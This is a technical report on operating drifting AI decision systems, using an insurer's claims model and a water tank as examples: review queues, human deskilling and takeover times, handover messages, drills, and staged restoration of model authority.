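Some cases may be too risky for the model to decide at all, however long the queue is. If an organisation sets a limit on the expected cost of the model's errors, each drift state has a minimum rate of referrals. Wang and Rachev show that the queue can stay finite within that limit if

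average minimum referrals over time < reviewers' total capacity

If more cases need review on average than reviewers can handle, either the queue grows indefinitely or the model must decide cases that break the limit. No threshold avoids this, so the organisation needs more reviewers or fewer cases.

Suppose the insurer must refer 100 claims a day in normal conditions and 300 during drift, and drift is present for a share d of the time. The condition is then

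100 × (1 − d) + 300 × d < 200

which gives d < 0.5. The claims system is stable on average only if drift lasts less than half the time.

This requirement is weak because it ensures only that the queue will eventually clear, and people may have to wait far too long in the meantime. If the model goes stale for 14 days once every two years, d is about 2% and average referrals are about 104 a day, far below capacity, but the backlog still reaches 1,400 claims each time. An insurer that reviews 200 claims a day and promises answers within three days also needs to limit the backlog to 600 claims.

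### Checking the simulation

Wang and Rachev tested their policy on a simulated content-moderation service over 10,000 minutes. Ten posts arrive each minute, most with low risk scores. Letting the model decide a post adds a penalty of 50 times the square of the post's risk score in normal conditions, and 100 times the square during drift. Drift begins after 20 minutes on average and lasts five, so it's present a fifth of the time. Each review adds a penalty of 2, plus 0.5 for every minute the post is with the reviewers. Five reviewers each finish 1.2 posts a minute, which makes 6 a minute in total, although the paper gives 7.5.

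The researchers compared their policy with one fixed threshold and with a policy that responds to the queue but not to drift.

| Policy | Average cost | Average number of posts with reviewers | Severe error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 58.37 | 0.22 | 40.85% |
| Responds to the queue only | 27.00 | 5.78 | 4.65% |
| Responds to the queue and drift | 26.05 | 6.14 | 2.54% |

The full policy's cost was 55.4% lower than the fixed threshold's. Most of the reduction came from responding to the queue, since information about drift lowered the cost only from 27.00 to 26.05. Drift information had a larger effect on severe errors, which fell by nearly half.

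The comparison with the fixed threshold is unconvincing. The paper says that policy caused massive queues, yet reviewers under it had 0.22 posts on average. At 1.2 posts a minute each, they would have finished about 0.26 a minute, or 2.6% of arrivals. Reviewing only the riskiest 2.6% of posts would cost about 57 a minute, close to the 58.37 in the table. So the table probably lists costs per minute, and the fixed policy left its reviewers almost idle.

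A better fixed threshold appears to beat the supposedly optimal policy. With the published settings, referring every post that scores above 0.27 sends 4.9 posts a minute to reviewers. Errors then cost about 9.2 a minute, reviews 9.7 and queueing 3.3, for a total of about 22. No policy could bring the total below about 19, even if posts never waited for a reviewer, so the best possible saving over this threshold is about 14%. The simulation, or the table that reports it, probably contains an error, and an operator should not expect a 55% saving from a variable threshold.

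### Where the proof is loose

The result that the threshold rises with the backlog requires V to be convex in q but does not depend on the simulation. Convexity here means that each extra case in the queue adds at least as much future cost as the one before. Wang and Rachev start with V = 0, apply the model's one-step update repeatedly and argue that every update preserves convexity. This is easy to see for the waiting costs and the switches between drift states, but their argument for two other steps is loose.

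For completed reviews, the proof cites a standard result about queues. This step also requires that V never decrease as the queue grows. The proof omits this condition, but it holds here because waiting costs money.

The larger gap is in the choice between the model and a reviewer. The paper describes this choice as the lower of two convex functions and says that the result inherits convexity. In general it does not. The lower of (x − 1)² and (x + 1)², for example, has two dips with a hump between them. The step works here because the two functions are the same curve shifted by one case. Let a be the cost of a decision by the model, r the cost of a review and v the future cost from the previous update. The new cost is

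f(q) = the smaller of a + v(q) and r + v(q + 1)

Convexity requires f(q) + f(q + 2) ≥ 2f(q + 1), and there are four cases to check.

| Best choice at q | Best choice at q + 2 | f(q) + f(q + 2) equals | Which is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model | 2a + v(q) + v(q + 2) | 2a + 2v(q + 1) |
| Reviewer | Reviewer | 2r + v(q + 1) + v(q + 3) | 2r + 2v(q + 2) |
| Reviewer | Model | a + r + v(q + 1) + v(q + 2) | a + r + v(q + 1) + v(q + 2) |
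| Model | Reviewer | a + r + v(q) + v(q + 3) | a + r + v(q + 1) + v(q + 2) |

Every entry in the last column is the total cost of two permitted choices at q + 1, so it is at least 2f(q + 1). The conclusion about backlogs therefore holds.

The result about drift is less secure. Its main assumption compares the rise in the model's cost with the rise in the shadow price. An operator can't check this assumption in advance, because the shadow price is part of the solution to the optimization problem. The assumption also has to hold at every risk score. In the simulation, a post with a score of zero has zero cost with or without drift, so the assumption holds only if drift never raises the shadow price. That is unlikely when drift sends more posts to reviewers. The threshold can still fall, as it does in the paper's figure, because the proof needs the assumption to hold only near the threshold.

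### What the model assumes about monitoring and people

The controller in *Operating Imperfect AI* always has correct information about whether drift is present. The insurer's audits, however, take about 4.5 days to reveal a stale model, and some alarms are false. If the insurer tightens its referral rule after every alarm, it will sometimes fill its queue when the model is not stale.

Wang and Rachev also assume that a higher score always means a higher risk, even during drift. Convincing forged invoices break this assumption, because the model gives them low risk scores. If the scores were unrelated to which of the stale model's decisions were wrong, 200 extra referrals a day would catch only about 20 of its 100 daily errors. If the errors are concentrated in coastal claims, referring all 100 coastal claims would catch about 64 errors. This would just fit within the reviewers' spare capacity,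 though a busy day would still leave a backlog.

The model assumes that any number of cases can wait. An insurance claim can sit in a queue for a week, but a car waiting in a junction blocks other traffic, and the water tank may overflow before anyone answers. Systems that can't wait safely need a time limit after which a fallback acts without a human reply.

Finally, Wang and Rachev assume that reviewers are always right and work at the same speed however long the queue is. They acknowledge this and suggest adding fatigue to the model. If accuracy falls under pressure, each referral helps less just as it causes longer waits, so the insurer should refer fewer claims than the model indicates. How much accuracy falls depends partly on reviewers' skill and attention.

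### Rationing review

An insurer whose reviewers are full has five main options, and each puts the cost on different people.

| Option | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|
| Rank cases by harm | People with low-ranked cases, who wait longest or get the model's decision |
| Use the fixed rule for small claims | Small claimants with unusual cases, and the insurer when the rule pays false claims |
| Delay what can wait | The customers whose claims the insurer postpones |
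| Refuse new work | Would-be customers, and the operator through lost income |
| Call in reserve staff | The operator, and anyone who relied on the staff's usual work |

Ranking should account for how long each review takes. Suppose a small claim has a 40% chance of a €400 error and takes 15 minutes to review. Reviewing it prevents €160 of expected harm, or €640 per hour. A claim for a flooded house may have a 10% chance of a €5,000 error and take an hour, so reviewing it prevents €500 per hour. The small claim comes first on this measure, but an insurer could reasonably reserve some reviews for claims where an error would leave someone homeless. When the model's scores are unreliable, the insurer can rank claims by facts that do not come from the model, such as the sum at stake or whether the house is habitable. It also needs to set a maximum wait, because a steady flow of urgent claims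 could otherwise delay the others indefinitely.

Letting the fixed rule decide 100 small referrals a day would prevent the backlog. The rule errs on 7% of claims overall, but suppose it errs on 15% of these harder ones. Its 15 wrong decisions a day would then cost €84,000 over 14 days. Leaving the same number of claims in the queue would cost €28,000 in reviews and €196,000 in waiting, at €10 per claim-day. The rule is cheaper as long as a day's wait costs more than about €3 per claim.

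Postponing the 100 least urgent referrals each day changes who waits but leaves the total waiting time the same. The urgent claims go straight to a reviewer, while the 1,400 postponed claims wait about 14 days each, which is again 19,600 claim-days. The insurer can shorten the wait by running the refreshed model on the backlog. If two-thirds of the postponed claims were referred only because of the stricter rule, the model can decide about 933 of them. Reviewers would clear the other 467 in less than five days.

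Refusing new work is most useful before a crisis begins. Waymo stopped its San Francisco service at 4 a.m. on 23 November 2026 because storms and flooding were forecast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). This left riders without the service in Thanksgiving week but kept the cars out of the way of emergency crews. An insurer is less free to refuse work because it owes decisions to customers who already hold policies. It could stop selling new policies, but that would reduce claims only gradually.

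Reserve staff help most if they arrive early. If they start on day 5 and can decide another 100 claims a day, the backlog stops growing at 500. The team then reviews 300 claims a day, so a new referral waits less than two days. If the reserve stays on after the refresh, the whole team clears the backlog in two and a half days. The insurer has to pay for the reserve's training and availability even in quiet periods, and if the staff come from another department, that department's customers wait instead.

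In the Cyprus Mail article on the power cut, Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls on the federal government to regulate remote operations and ensure there is a backup for catastrophic failures. Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) puts Waymo's remote assistance staff at about 70 and says the company claims to have strengthened its surge staffing but gave no numbers. If a company has too few staff in reserve, emergency services may have to step in. During the December power cut, first responders moved stopped robotaxis in at least four of the incidents that San Francisco recorded.

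## Preparing people to take over

Having enough reviewers does not help if they can no longer judge a claim well without the model. The queue calculations assumed no reviewer mistakes. If reviewers are wrong on a share e of claims, a review with no queue costs €20 + €400 × e. The fixed rule costs €60 per claim on the harder referrals, where it is wrong on 15%, and €28 on ordinary claims, where it is wrong on 7%. Reviewers therefore cost less than the rule on the harder referrals only if they are wrong on less than 10%, and on ordinary claims only if they are wrong on less than 2%.

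### Judging a case and taking control

People need different preparation for judging a referred case than for taking control of a running system.

| What the person needs | To judge a referred claim | To take control of the water tank |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes or an hour of work, and the claim can usually wait | Enough to act before the tank overflows or runs dry |
| Information | The claim file, and facts that the model did not have | The water level and its trend, the valve setting, and what the controller was doing |
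| Skill | Telling valid claims from false ones without the model's answer | Setting the valve smoothly while looking for the fault |
| Power to act | Permission to overrule the model, phone the customer and hold a payment | A working control for the valve, and permission to use it without asking |

At the insurer, reviewers judge cases, while the claims manager takes control of a running system when deciding whether to bring in the fixed rule. Years of reviewing claims do little to prepare someone for that decision.

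### How people lose practice

In her classic paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to people, including handling rare failures. Handling a failure takes manual skill and knowledge of the process, and people keep both only by using them. A reliable system gives operators few chances to practice. When it fails, an operator who is out of practice has to control a process that is behaving strangely, which takes more skill than normal operation.

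Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator in a process plant moves the process to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around its target. At the water tank, an operator out of practice might open the valve too far, then close it too far in response, and be unable to tell whether the fault or the corrections are causing the swings.

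Operators also need to know the current state of the process, which takes time to learn. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over at once acts with much less information.

Watching an automated process is a poor substitute for running it. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention on a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The system therefore needs alarms to detect abnormal conditions.

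Bainbridge also objected to graceful degradation in automatic systems. A controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until the fault is too large to control. For example, a controller may keep the level steady in a slowly leaking tank by opening the inlet valve a little more each day. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. Planned authority levels can meet this objection only if each reduction is impossible to miss and the system reports how much it is compensating to stay within its limits.

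*Ironies of Automation* is an argument and doesn't measure how fast skills fade. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of the argument in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and then had to continue after it failed. Those who understood the situation less well took longer to decide. The loss of understanding depended on how much control people had kept while the system worked. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from actively working out the answer to passively receiving it. The experiment is better evidence about attention than about skills fading over years.

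A later experiment by Endsley and Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), put 30 people through simulated control tasks with several automation failures. Having the system carry out actions helped most while the automation worked, but participants recovered worse from failures if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. The later paper *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* reports somewhat mixed results from the few studies that systematically compared degrees of automation. The insurer should not assume that its "recommendations only" level keeps reviewers in practice, since they may simply accept the recommendations.

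### Doctors working without a familiar tool

More direct measurements come from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors who examine the bowel with a camera at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

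Before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). Afterwards, on days without the software, they did so in 22.4% (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the estimated odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

This was an observational study, so something other than the software may have caused the fall. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with the software. Budzyń and colleagues attribute this mainly to the suspension of Poland's screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*,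 adds that the patients differed between the two periods in ways that statistical adjustment may not fully remove. The study also did not record how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they search for growths.

Another of the study's results supports the sceptics. The detection rate on days with the software was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%. If the software normally helps, a change in patients or workload may have lowered detection on days with and without it. Worse searching habits could have done the same, so the figures do not settle the question. The researchers call the work hypothesis-generating in a published reply to letters about the study.

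A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the doctors used detection software, and counted how many colonoscopies found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
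|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. For the experienced doctors, however, the confidence interval allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after the removal. The trial also used different software and a different measure, so it does not refute the Polish result, but it makes a large and general loss of skill less likely. An insurer has better reason to test its own reviewers than to assume that they have either kept or lost their skill.

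### How long a takeover takes

Automated driving provides the most measurements of how quickly people take control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compiles 520 average times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The times run from a take-over request or a critical event until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Almost all the studies used simulators.

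Drivers holding a device such as a phone took 1.33 seconds longer on average to take over. Drivers responded 1.41 seconds faster to an audible request than to a purely visual one, though five or fewer studies made that comparison. They were one second faster the second time they took over.

An average is a bad basis for a time limit because many people are slower than average. Response times also have a long tail of slow responses, which pulls the mean above the median. In 14 studies that reported both, the mean was about 12% higher. Suppose that individual times follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for data with such a tail, with this ratio and a mean of 2.72 seconds. The share of drivers who would miss each limit is then:

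| Time limit | Drivers who have not yet taken over |
|---|---|
| 2.7 seconds (the mean) | 40% |
| 5.4 seconds | 5% |
| 7.4 seconds | 1% |
| 10.7 seconds | 0.1% |

These figures describe an average condition. Conditions with longer average times also had a wider spread between drivers (correlation 0.82), so a distracted group needs more extra time than the rise in its average suggests. Martens and Zhang (2020), who both worked on the 129-study analysis, warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individuals could have taken much longer than the averages, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution.

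Drivers who respond slowly could sometimes have responded faster. Drivers with more time available took 1.35 seconds longer to respond on average, and the slowest group had a 60-second countdown. Some of them probably finished what they were doing first. A time limit should therefore be based on tests with the same urgency and distractions as the real situation.

Drivers who take over quickly may do so badly. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, a newer review of 51 studies, associates shorter takeover times with more abrupt movements, less steady lane-keeping and a moderate increase in crashes. It also links heavier traffic with faster takeovers and urgent requests with slower ones, whereas the 2019 analysis found the opposite for both. Because of this disagreement, neither review can be used to set a time limit for a new system.

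The driving figures don't apply to the water tank, where an operator may be asleep at home. Suppose the tank will run dry in two hours and a reserve supply takes 25 minutes to stop the water level falling. The operator then has to open the reserve within 95 minutes. If answering the alarm takes up to 10 minutes, the journey 30 and understanding the situation another 30, a person can do it in 70 minutes. If the journey takes an hour at night, the total is 100 minutes and an automatic fallback has to act first. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge argues that people should not build the process if no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

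### Air France 447

Even qualified professionals who are already at the controls can fail to take over. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. According to the final report (2012) of the BEA, France's air accident investigators, the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight controls also switched from their normal mode to an alternate one that no longer protected the aircraft against a stall. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The captain was resting, so two co-pilots had to take over.

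The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never identified the stall or applied the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Correct airspeed readings returned after about a minute. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

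The BEA lists the lack of a clear display of the airspeed discrepancies detected by the computers among the contributing factors. It also found that the co-pilots had no high-altitude training in manual flying or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The accident therefore supports the fairly narrow lesson that a sudden handover can fail when people do not know what has stopped working and have not practised for those conditions. It is weak evidence that automation erodes skills, because the co-pilots had never received the relevant training. It also does not show how often such handovers fail, and other crews lost their airspeed readings in cruise and kept control.

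### A handover message for the claims system

A usable message tells people what changed, since when, which outputs they should not trust, what the system will do next and how long they have. Suppose the audits have found 20 errors in four days and most of them involve coastal claims. The insurer could send this to the claims manager, the head of reviewers and the engineers:

| Question | Message |
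|---|---|
| What changed? | Audits found 20 errors in the last 200 decisions. About 8 is normal. Coastal claims account for 13 of them. The cause is not yet known. |
| Since when? | Probably since Monday. |
| What should you not trust? | The model's decisions and scores on coastal claims, including claims decided since Monday. Inland results look normal so far. |
| What will the system do next? | It has stopped deciding coastal claims and is sending them to reviewers, about 100 a day. It still settles inland claims up to €20,000. It will not cancel any policy without approval. |
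| How long do you have? | Confirm by 4 p.m. that reviewers can take these claims. If nobody does, the fixed rule will decide them. This arrangement ends in 14 days unless the claims manager renews it. |

The message separates the audit findings from the diagnosis. If it listed a fraud ring as the cause before anyone had checked the data feed, reviewers might look for forged invoices and overlook missing photographs. The fourth answer also covers what the system still does, because staff who think the model is off will not watch its inland decisions.

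A message asking an operator to take over should set the deadline at the last moment when the operator's action would still work. If a tank will run dry in two hours and preventing that takes 25 minutes, the operator has 95 minutes to respond. The message should also state what will happen if nobody replies.

Reviewers need a shorter notice on each coastal claim, with the reason for the referral and the facts to check. The system should hide the model's answer until the reviewer has recorded a decision. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, describe automation bias, in which clinicians defer to a suggestion even when it is wrong. Seeing the model's score can lead reviewers to make the same mistake, even when it appears next to a warning not to trust it.

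### Drills without the model

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods of work or simulation without AI, and auditing performance separately with and without it. Nobody knows how often people need such practice. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that loss of skill has no established solution. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical.

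Practice on live cases can also harm the people it is meant to protect. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the software, so they could miss some if it were switched off for training. The insurer can avoid this problem by practicing on old claims whose correct answers it knows. Three drills would cover its main needs, in addition to its tests of the fixed rule.

| Drill | What staff do | What the insurer scores |
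|---|---|---|
| Blind review | Decide settled claims without seeing the model's answer | False claims paid, valid claims refused, and minutes per claim |
| Surprise handover | Respond to an unannounced message in a copy of the claims system | Time to the first correct action, understanding of the message, and use of untrusted outputs |
| Full stop | Choose the 200 most urgent of an old day's 1,100 claims | Urgent claims left out |

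The insurer can set the pass mark for the blind review at the break-even point between reviewers and the rule. If reviewers err on 10% or more of the harder claims, the rule would do the job at no greater cost. The insurer should count wrong refusals separately, because a reviewer can catch every false claim by refusing almost everything.

Small tests will miss a real decline. The insurer needs about 430 claims in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 5% to 10% at the usual 5% significance level. A team of 20 reviewers could cover this with 22 claims each per quarter, which would cost about €8,800 in review time. The results would apply only to the team as a whole, because 22 claims are far too few to rank individuals. Budzyń and colleagues also had too few examinations per doctor to measure individual changes reliably.

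In the surprise handover, the insurer should ask each person to answer the message's five questions in their own words before acting. It can also plant a few coastal claims that the model confidently gets wrong, and show reviewers the model's answers despite the warning. If reviewers approve many more of these claims than they do in the blind review, they are still relying on the model.

The first attempt matters most, because drivers took control a second faster the next time and a real failure will probably come without a rehearsal just beforehand. The insurer should also look at the slowest times instead of the average. In 59 independent drills, there is a 95% chance that at least one will be slower than 95% of all takeovers, because the chance that none will be is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. With ten drills the chance is only 40%, so a time limit based on so few needs a generous margin.

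The full stop tests whether staff can set priorities without the model's scores. If 50 of the 1,100 claims are urgent, a random selection of 200 would include about nine of them. A team that finds 45 is doing much better than chance, but the five it missed may include a family with no heating. The insurer should examine each miss, because a good overall score can hide a kind of claim that reviewers consistently overlook.

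At the water tank, operators can practice controlling the valve by hand for 20 minutes when the tank is about half full, with the automatic backup ready to take over. Their score should include how far the level strays from its target, how long it takes to settle and how many times they move the valve. Bainbridge described repeated overshooting as a sign of lost practice. Operators should train for dangerous levels on a simulator, which can be simple if it only has to teach how the tank behaves, but has to be realistic if they need fast, accurate reactions.

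Some drills should include faults the operators have not seen before. Bainbridge points out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should teach general strategies. One drill might give the operator a level sensor that disagrees with the flow readings and no written procedure that fits. A good response would be to find an independent reading, keep the level away from both limits and call for help early. The operator can score well without identifying the fault.

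## Restoring authority and assigning responsibility for it

The alarms usually stop once the fixed rule or a team of reviewers has taken over from a stale model, but this doesn't mean the model is fit to return.

The drift may only have paused. A fraud ring that submits forged invoices may stop while the fixed rule is rejecting them and start again when the model is restored. Other changes, such as storm damage, are seasonal.

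An alarm may also have stopped because the errors have become part of its baseline. Suppose an alarm goes off when today's error rate exceeds the average of the last 30 days by more than 3 percentage points. If the error rate jumps from 4% to 10% and stays there, the average rises by 0.2 points a day. After 15 days the gap is down to 3 points and the alarm stops, although the model is as bad as before. Staff might credit a refresh that went live on day 14. Sadeghian and colleagues avoid this problem in their checks on the data feed by updating the normal values only with cases that pass the checks, so corrupt data cannot shift those values.

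A CUSUM with a fixed reference value does not adapt in this way, but its score resets to zero when the insurer restarts it for a restored model. A stale model would then take about 4.6 days to reach the threshold of 8, so a few days without an alarm after a restart are very weak evidence that the restored model is sound.

Finally, the insurer may have withdrawn the claims on which the model failed, as in the coastal example. Auditing the model's shadow decisions on those claims helps only if the auditors check a fair sample of them.

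### Missing outcomes

Suppose the insurer responds to an alarm by having people review the 100 claims a day that the model scores as riskiest. The stale model gets 100 of its 1,000 daily claims wrong. Of these errors, 30 are among the reviewed claims and 70 are among the 900 that nobody checks.

| Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Errors found ÷ claims reviewed (30 ÷ 100) | 30% |
| Errors found ÷ all claims (30 ÷ 1,000) | 3% |
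| All errors ÷ all claims (100 ÷ 1,000) | 10% |

The insurer can calculate only the first two figures. One makes the model look three times as bad as it is, and the other makes it look better than a healthy model, which has a 4% error rate.

The solution is to audit some of the other claims at random. If the insurer picks 50 of the 900 each day, each claim has a 1 in 18 chance of selection, so each error found represents about 18 errors. Suppose the auditors find four. The estimated total is then 30 + 4 × 18 = 102 errors, or 10.2% of all claims. In general,

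estimated errors = sum over all errors found of (1 ÷ the chance of checking that claim)

The statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published this method in 1952. It gives the right answer on average however the errors are distributed, provided that every claim had some chance of selection and the insurer knows that chance. Weighting cannot correct for claims that the auditors could never have picked, such as phone claims if the audit list includes only online ones.

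The estimate is noisy because each extra error found adds 1.8 percentage points. A single day's figure is typically off by about 3 points, and a five-day average by about 1.5.

Weighting also corrects for audits that focus on large claims. Suppose the auditors check 20 of the 100 large claims and 30 of the 900 small ones, and find four errors among the large claims and one among the small. The unweighted error rate is 5 ÷ 50, or 10%, which suggests a stale model. Weighting each large claim checked by 5 and each small one by 30 gives an estimate of 4 × 5 + 1 × 30 = 50 errors in 1,000 claims, or 5%. But this uneven sample of 50 gives about as much information about the overall rate as 36 evenly chosen claims would. An even sample is better for deciding whether to restore a model.

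If five of the 50 audited claims are still unresolved and the auditors find two errors in the other 45, the error rate in the sample is between 4% (2 ÷ 50) and 14% (7 ÷ 50). Leaving out the five gives 4.4%, but this assumes that they are no harder than the rest. They are probably harder, since a claim may be unresolved because nobody can trace the garage that issued the invoice.

Reviewers' everyday decisions are a poor substitute for audited answers. If the model errs on 4% of claims and reviewers independently err on 5%, they will disagree on 8.6%, which will make a healthy model look almost stale. If reviewers see the model's recommendations and tend to copy them, their decisions will hide its staleness.

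The insurer can score a shadow decision because a claim's validity does not depend on who decides it. The water level in the tank, however, depends on the backup's valve setting, so operators cannot observe what the learned controller's setting would have done. They can compare the controller's demand forecasts with the measured outflow, but they need a simulation to test its valve commands.

### Deciding how much evidence is enough

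Showing that a healthy model is wrong on less than 8% of decisions takes 937 audits, or 19 days at 50 a day. Raising audits to 200 a day cuts the time to five days. If an audit costs €20, the same as a review, the 150 extra audits a day cost €15,000 over the five days. If the model is healthy, restoring its authority 14 days sooner saves €168,000 compared with the fixed rule.

Five days of audits cover the same number of decisions over a shorter period, so they are also less likely to include unusual conditions, such as a storm or the end of a month. The insurer therefore needs to keep auditing after the model returns to service.

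The insurer should set the pass mark before it sees the results. Using an exact binomial bound, it can accept up to 52 errors in 937 decisions, which shows with 95% confidence that the model errs on less than 7% of decisions and so does better than the fixed rule. A healthy model makes about 37 errors in that many decisions and passes about 99% of the time. A refreshed model that errs on 5% passes about 80% of the time, and a stale one that errs on 10% almost never passes. A pass mark based on Hoeffding's inequality would be too strict, because it would require an observed error rate of about 4% or less, and a healthy model would fail about half the time.

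Repeating the test makes it more likely that a model that should fail will pass. A model with a 7% error rate, no better than the rule, has about a 4% chance of passing by luck. If the insurer tests it five times on new samples, it has about a 20% chance of passing at least once. After a failure, the insurer should repair or refresh the model, or find a fault in the test, before testing again.

### Restoring authority in stages

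The insurer should first name the cause of the trouble, because this determines which model to test.

| Cause | Model to run in shadow | What else the insurer needs to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt data feed | The unchanged model | The feed has passed its checks for long enough to rule out a fault that comes and goes |
| Faulty release | The corrected or earlier version | Its settings and data formats match |
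| Changed world | A refreshed model | Its training data include cases from after the change |
| Unknown | The best model available | It will make only small, reversible decisions until someone finds the cause |

During the shadow test, the fixed rule decides the claims, and auditors score the model on a random sample of all claims. If the model passes, the insurer can return authority to it in stages and leave the remaining claims with the fixed rule. The next table assumes that the model's and the rule's errors are each spread evenly across claims.

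| Stage | Claims the model decides each day | Shortest stay | Daily cost of waiting if the model is healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow only | 0 | 5 days | €12,000 |
| Inland claims up to €5,000 | 810 | 7 days | €2,280 |
| All claims up to €5,000 | 900 | 7 days | €1,200 |
| All claims up to €20,000 | 1,000 | 7 days before the insurer cuts audits back to 50 a day | None |

Each hold lasts a week because live operation can reveal problems that a shadow test can't. Fraudsters may change their behaviour once the model is paying claims again, and a faulty connection to the payment system may appear only when real money moves. A week is also long enough for the monitor to detect a stale model. With 200 audits a day, a healthy model averages eight errors a day and a stale one averages 20. The CUSUM's reference value becomes 13.1, and a stale model would push the CUSUM past its threshold of 8 within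 three days about 95% of the time.

The two restricted stages cost €24,360 in total if the model is healthy. This is worth paying if they reduce the chance of a €3.6 million fraud by at least 0.7 percentage points. If a trigger fires at any stage, the system should drop back at once, and the insurer should look for the cause before restarting the process. Missing evidence should also stop progress, as it does in Sadeghian and colleagues' canary.

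Automatic cancellations should return last because they need their own test. If the model proposes 20 cancellations a day, auditors need 47 days to check 937 of them, even if they check every one. A person should keep approving cancellations until that check is complete.

*Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* takes a more automatic approach. It treats recovery as the reverse of degradation and uses a single program for both, which avoids separate rules that might conflict. When conditions improve, the program strengthens the weakened requirement as far as it predicts the system can meet it. For example, when the water clears, the underwater vehicle again has to find its pipeline within 5 seconds instead of 15.

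The method works well when a sensor can measure the condition that caused the reduction in authority, such as murky water, but the insurer has no comparable way to measure whether invoices are honest. The program also uses a model of the system's surroundings to predict what the system can achieve, and that model may be stale too. Automatic restoration is therefore more suitable after a brief loss of a data feed than after an unexplained rise in errors.

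The learned controller at the water tank should first resume control on a day of ordinary demand, when the tank is about half full. Operators can limit it to a narrow range of valve settings at first and widen the range after it has handled a full week, including the weekend. The verified backup should stay ready throughout.

### If a refresh never becomes possible

A temporary reduction can last for years if staff keep renewing it. The insurer could allow only two renewals of the 14-day limit, so that after six weeks the claims manager must choose whether to replace the model, retire it or revalidate it for a narrower use.

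Using the model for fewer kinds of claim makes sense if its errors are concentrated in some of them. If the rise in errors is all in coastal claims, permanently using the fixed rule for those claims would cost €1,200 a day more than a healthy model, or €438,000 a year. The insurer might accept this if a refresh would cost more. If the errors are spread evenly, there is no group of claims to separate out. Using the rule for every claim costs about €4.4 million a year more than a healthy model, which would justify a large investment in a replacement.

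Revalidating the model requires new audits. If the insurer compares 20 kinds of claim and keeps the model for those with the fewest errors, some will have been chosen because they had few errors by chance. The insurer should define the narrower use first, then test the model on fresh claims of that kind. Software should also enforce the limit, because staff may forget why the model no longer handles coastal claims.

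Retirement should remove the model from every place where it could start again, including the list of versions available for rollback. Knight Capital left an unused function on its servers for nine years before a reused flag activated it. The insurer can still keep an offline copy to explain past decisions.

### Who may reduce, override and restore

Before an alarm occurs, the insurer has to name who holds each power, because a person who can see a problem but lacks permission to act on it is of little use in an emergency.

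| Power | Who holds it | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce authority | Automatic triggers, the engineer on duty, the head of reviewers or the claims manager | None in advance; the claims manager reviews it within a day |
| Override one decision | The reviewer handling the claim | None, but the reviewer records a reason |
| Keep the model in charge despite a trigger | The claims manager | An independent validator agrees, and the exception lasts one day |
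| Restore authority | The claims manager, one stage at a time | An independent validator confirms that the model passed |

Reducing authority should need less approval than restoring it, partly because each required approval can add delay. Suppose the insurer can reach each of three people within an hour 90% of the time, independently of the others. If any one of them may reduce the model's authority, someone can do so within the hour 99.9% of the time. If all three have to agree, the figure falls to 73%.

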